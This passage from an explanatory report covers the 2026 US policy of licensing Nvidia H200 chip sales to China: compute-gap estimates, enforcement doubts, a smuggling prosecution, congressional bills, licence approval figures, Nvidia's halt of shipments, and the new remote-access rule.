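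IFP estimated that a Chinese lab could match a B300 training cluster with H200s for about 50% more money. A server with eight B300s performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, and one with eight H200s performs 16 quadrillion, so the lab needs 2.25 times as many servers. H200 servers are cheaper, so the spending on servers rises by only 23%. Networking costs 2.25 times as much and energy about 1.5 times as much. Weighting these by their usual shares of a cluster's cost gives:

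(0.71 × 1.23) + (0.19 × 2.25) + (0.10 × 1.52) = 1.45

When running trained models, the H200 delivered between one-fifth as much performance per dollar as Blackwell and the same amount, depending on the task. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times better at this, but IFP found that the figure is per chip rather than per dollar and is based on the kind of task that suits Blackwell best.

IFP then estimated how much new computing power each country would acquire in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 times as much as China if AI companies used 8-bit arithmetic, or 49 times as much if they could fully use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the 8-bit lead to between 4.0 and 1.3 times, and the 4-bit lead to between 6.7 and 2.1 times. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as in its earlier study of the B30A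 but get 70% as much computing power per dollar, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies. It also assumed some smuggling of Blackwells in the H200 scenarios, so H200 sales do not account for the whole drop in the US lead.

A limit on volume makes a large difference. By TPP, 1 million H200s equal about 264,000 B300s. If China added them to the domestic production that IFP assumed in its B30A study, the US lead would fall from 31 times to about 12 times, or from about 12 times to 7 times if smuggling continued at its 2024 rate. This assumes that making the H200s would not take chips away from American buyers. Carnegie Endowment analysts likewise thought the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand chips or several million.

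McGuire considered a higher-end case in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. China would then gain more computing power that year than it could otherwise produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Split equally between Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest in operation in December 2025. McGuire used his high estimate of Chinese production, which makes the H200s' effect look smaller. But 3 million is about three times what the January rule later allowed.

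The value of a lead of a few years depends on how AI progresses in that time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* discusses an article by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser. They argued that the United States should tighten controls if AI is heading quickly towards superintelligence, because a rival would struggle to catch up. If progress levels off for a long time, the case for selling becomes stronger, since market share and widespread use would matter more than reaching a capability first.

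### Would the safeguards work?

In a December statement, Nvidia called sales to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department a "thoughtful balance". CNAS called the safeguards in the January rule "almost entirely unenforceable", and IAPS described the rule as tough guidelines with weak enforcement.

McGuire questioned two of the certifications. The promise not to delay American orders is hard to make honestly because high-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide, so almost any H200 production could affect someone else's supply. The promise about military use is doubtful because the most likely buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which have documented links to China's military and security services. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". The Commerce Department would struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly lied about either promise. McGuire concluded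 that the rule would protect very little unless officials applied it strictly, which would block most sales.

He also worried about the precedent. If a later rule covered the GB300, a top Blackwell product, and let China buy half as many as American customers had bought, China could receive 2.5 million of them in 2027. It would then add more than ten times as much computing power that year as it would without them.

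Huang told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should address military and criminal misuse by talking to each other and trying to agree on what not to use AI for. He did not explain how anyone would enforce such an agreement.

### The smuggling case

On 8 December 2025, the day of Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston unsealed a case against a network that had been smuggling H100s and H200s to China. They said its members had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had already pleaded guilty.

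Opponents of the sales criticized the timing, because the Justice Department was prosecuting people for exporting a chip that the president had just approved for sale. Nvidia responded that even second-hand sales of its older products face strict scrutiny. The case also casts some doubt on Huang's claim that China has plenty of computing power, because buyers had been willing to break the law for Hopper chips. Legal H200 sales would not necessarily end the smuggling, and IFP expected it to continue with Blackwell chips, which remained banned.

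### Congress

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the sales risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance". John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, warned that Chinese companies would copy Nvidia's technology and then try to put it out of business. Warren was still pressing Trump in September 2026, when she and fellow Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference about his meeting with Xi (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

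Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, chose to work with the policy. He wrote the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version. Legisletter's *AI Regulation* lists no action on the House version of the GAIN AI Act since 31 October 2025. Banks has since taken credit for the January rule, saying it incorporated his bill's core principles.

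The SAFE Chips Act would have stopped the sales by requiring the Commerce Department to refuse licences, for 30 months, for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced it in the Senate four days before Trump's announcement. Congress has not passed it, and it is not among the chip bills that leaders have agreed to add to this year's defence bill.

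The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced furthest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, Lawfare reported. It would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. Its cosponsors include the Republicans Michael McCaul and Mike Lawler and the Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, according to FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025).

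Banks's Senate version is friendlier to the administration. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy". The bill would ban exports of the most advanced chips, including Blackwell, to China for 18 months, but would still allow H200 sales. Before licensing a less advanced chip, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break the rules on who may use the chips, or give unauthorised users remote access. Under the January rule, the exporter makes these promises. The bill would make the government vouch for them too, but would not make them easier to check.

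Banks got the bill into the Senate's defence bill in July. Beijing called the chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include Banks's bill and two other export-control bills in the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include them. Leaders expected to release the text within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the package.

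## Licences, deliveries and Nvidia's withdrawal in 2026

A Chinese company needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to receive an H200. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Beijing let in far fewer, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November.

### Beijing's limits

By August 2026, Beijing was deciding on H200 imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing had approved the first deliveries to Tencent and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. James understood the US licences to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside mainland China.

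That condition conflicted with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Sites in Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, because Hong Kong is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

James linked the limits to China's pursuit of semiconductor independence, the motive Sacks had given in December 2025. The small batches fit that explanation.

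Nvidia also blamed Beijing for the low sales, telling investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200 products its licences covered (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). It took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the six months to 26 July.

### What BIS approved

In May, Reuters reported that BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, and its sources named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By mid-July, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other firms were among the latest to get approval for Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

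The quantities stayed confidential until 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the licence records. The Export Control Reform Act allows this when secrecy would be against the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about a quarter of them.

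Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total and the figures for four buyers, all of which are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | under 1% |
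| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69% |

Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought the approval rate showed that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly", but the January rule's 50% cap may explain the rate better than careful screening does. CNAS had estimated that the cap would allow the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. If that is right, BIS approved almost as many chips as the rule allowed, and it would have had to reject most of the 3.4 million requested even if it barely checked the buyers.

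McGuire found it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies on the Pentagon's list, and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The four listed buyers account for 31% of the approvals, but the records do not show how many chips they received. According to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. McGuire noted in January that Tencent was already on it. If the other three were all added after their licences were approved, listed companies' share at the time of approval was 17%.

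The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List, which is separate from the Pentagon's list, so these approvals did not necessarily break it. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Those companies therefore remained eligible to apply for H200s. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

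Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected "smuggling fronts", Maginfra and New Matrix. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast called them fake companies but did not say whether BIS had approved sales to them. The committee said Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

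Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. After Mast released the records, a BIS spokesperson defended the agency's licensing in general, telling CNBC that decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". Both accounts could be true, since Kessler could have hurried his own staff while other agencies still had a say.

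### What reached China

Almost no H200 chips were shipped to China in the first half of 2026. Records described the approved chips as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May, according to a Washington Examiner report cited by Inquisitr.

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments had started, but that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that he also called the quantity "trivial". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers and negligible deliveries.

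Nvidia's accounts support Kessler. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July. Its total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so the shipments brought in less than $1 billion.

Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Reuters later reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). For Tencent, that would be about 7% of the 150,000 chips BIS approved.

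Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. That was about half of what Nvidia made from H20s in the quarter when the government blocked them in 2025. Because Nvidia had grown so much, the sales made up only 2.2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

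### How many chips, and how much tax?

The revenue allows a rough estimate of the number of chips, although it needs a price. IFP's cost comparison implies one: if 2.25 times as many servers cost only 23% more, an H200 server costs about 55% as much as a B300 server with the same number of chips. If the chips' prices differ by the same proportion, the reported B300 price of $53,000 gives:

$53,000 × 0.55 = about $29,000 per H200

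$2,400,000,000 ÷ $29,000 = about 83,000 chips

This estimate of 83,000 chips is about 9% of the total that BIS approved. A price of $20,000 per chip would raise it to 120,000 chips (14%), while $40,000 would lower it to 60,000 (7%). The estimate is roughly consistent with the Reuters report, since 83,000 chips would supply about eight companies with 10,000 each, and BIS had cleared about ten firms by May. The $2.4 billion may include some other equipment, which would make the true number of chips lower.

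If the 25% cut applied to the full amount, the government's share would be:

$2,400,000,000 × 0.25 = $600 million

The $600 million figure is also an estimate. Nvidia confirmed in its filings that licensed H200s faced the 25% tariff, but the government received less if the chips' customs value was lower than the price the Chinese customers paid.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Huang resigned on 12 November, after news reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia's board set up a committee of independent directors to investigate. The company made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as its first board chair.

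Five days later, on the quarterly earnings call, Kress told analysts that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. The company's forecasts included no revenue from them. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) quoted the statement but reported no reason for the decision. Jones said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", a general remark that does not explain why the shipments stopped.

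Caixin thought the new management was clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been. It may have been, but Beijing had been restricting the sales for months before the resignation, so the timing does not show which consideration mattered most to Nvidia. On 19 November the company said only that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China." It maintained that its earlier shipments were legal and authorised by BIS.

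The January rule remained in force, so BIS could still approve H200 exports after Nvidia had stopped making them. In response to Mast's release, the Commerce Department said its approach to H200 licences "is based on" that rule and defended its security requirements.

### The remote-access rule

In the same week, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But a Chinese lab could still rent chips, including Blackwell chips that Nvidia could not sell to China, from a data centre that someone else owned in another country, such as Singapore or Malaysia.

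The May guidance had annoyed some Republicans. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why it appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without licences should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called that answer "unacceptable".

The new rule addresses the rental problem. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect when the government published it on 19 November. BIS usually writes export rules, but it said in its press release that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

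Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main licensing changes. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or its parent is American and the exporter reports the sale. BIS chose these five countries because it thought chips sent there might be diverted.

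Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can continue until 21 December. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, about five times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter. Although the two figures measure different things, renting abroad appears to have become a much bigger business than the H200 trade.

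SemiAnalysis expected that Chinese labs might move their training to China and run finished models overseas. The labs would then need more chips in China, just after Nvidia had stopped supplying the H200.

### Huang's return and the December hearings

Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after a unanimous board vote. Nvidia said the board had consulted senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The board had also formed a committee to oversee export controls, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer. The announcement did not mention selling H200s to China.

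Trump, who had publicly called for Huang's return, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. He also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). On 30 November, Nvidia said its expanded compliance programme would use its monitoring software with cloud companies outside the United States, covering more than 100,000 chips.

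Huang still supported the sales. In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he repeated his argument that restrictions would give Huawei a protected market, and compared the danger to American losses in 5G telecoms equipment.

Huang then testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and said he had "great confidence" that its customers do not send chips to China. He also said he did not believe that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation, had done so.

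Senators of both parties were sceptical. Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of the countries the new rule covers. Pete Ricketts, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE Chips Act, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned Huang about smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." She then asked how Trump could be sure that nobody had broken the law, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

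The committee also wanted to question Lutnick, whose department had approved the licences. After hearing that he might not attend, it authorised a subpoena to compel his testimony if he failed to appear on 17 December. Lutnick said he would attend.
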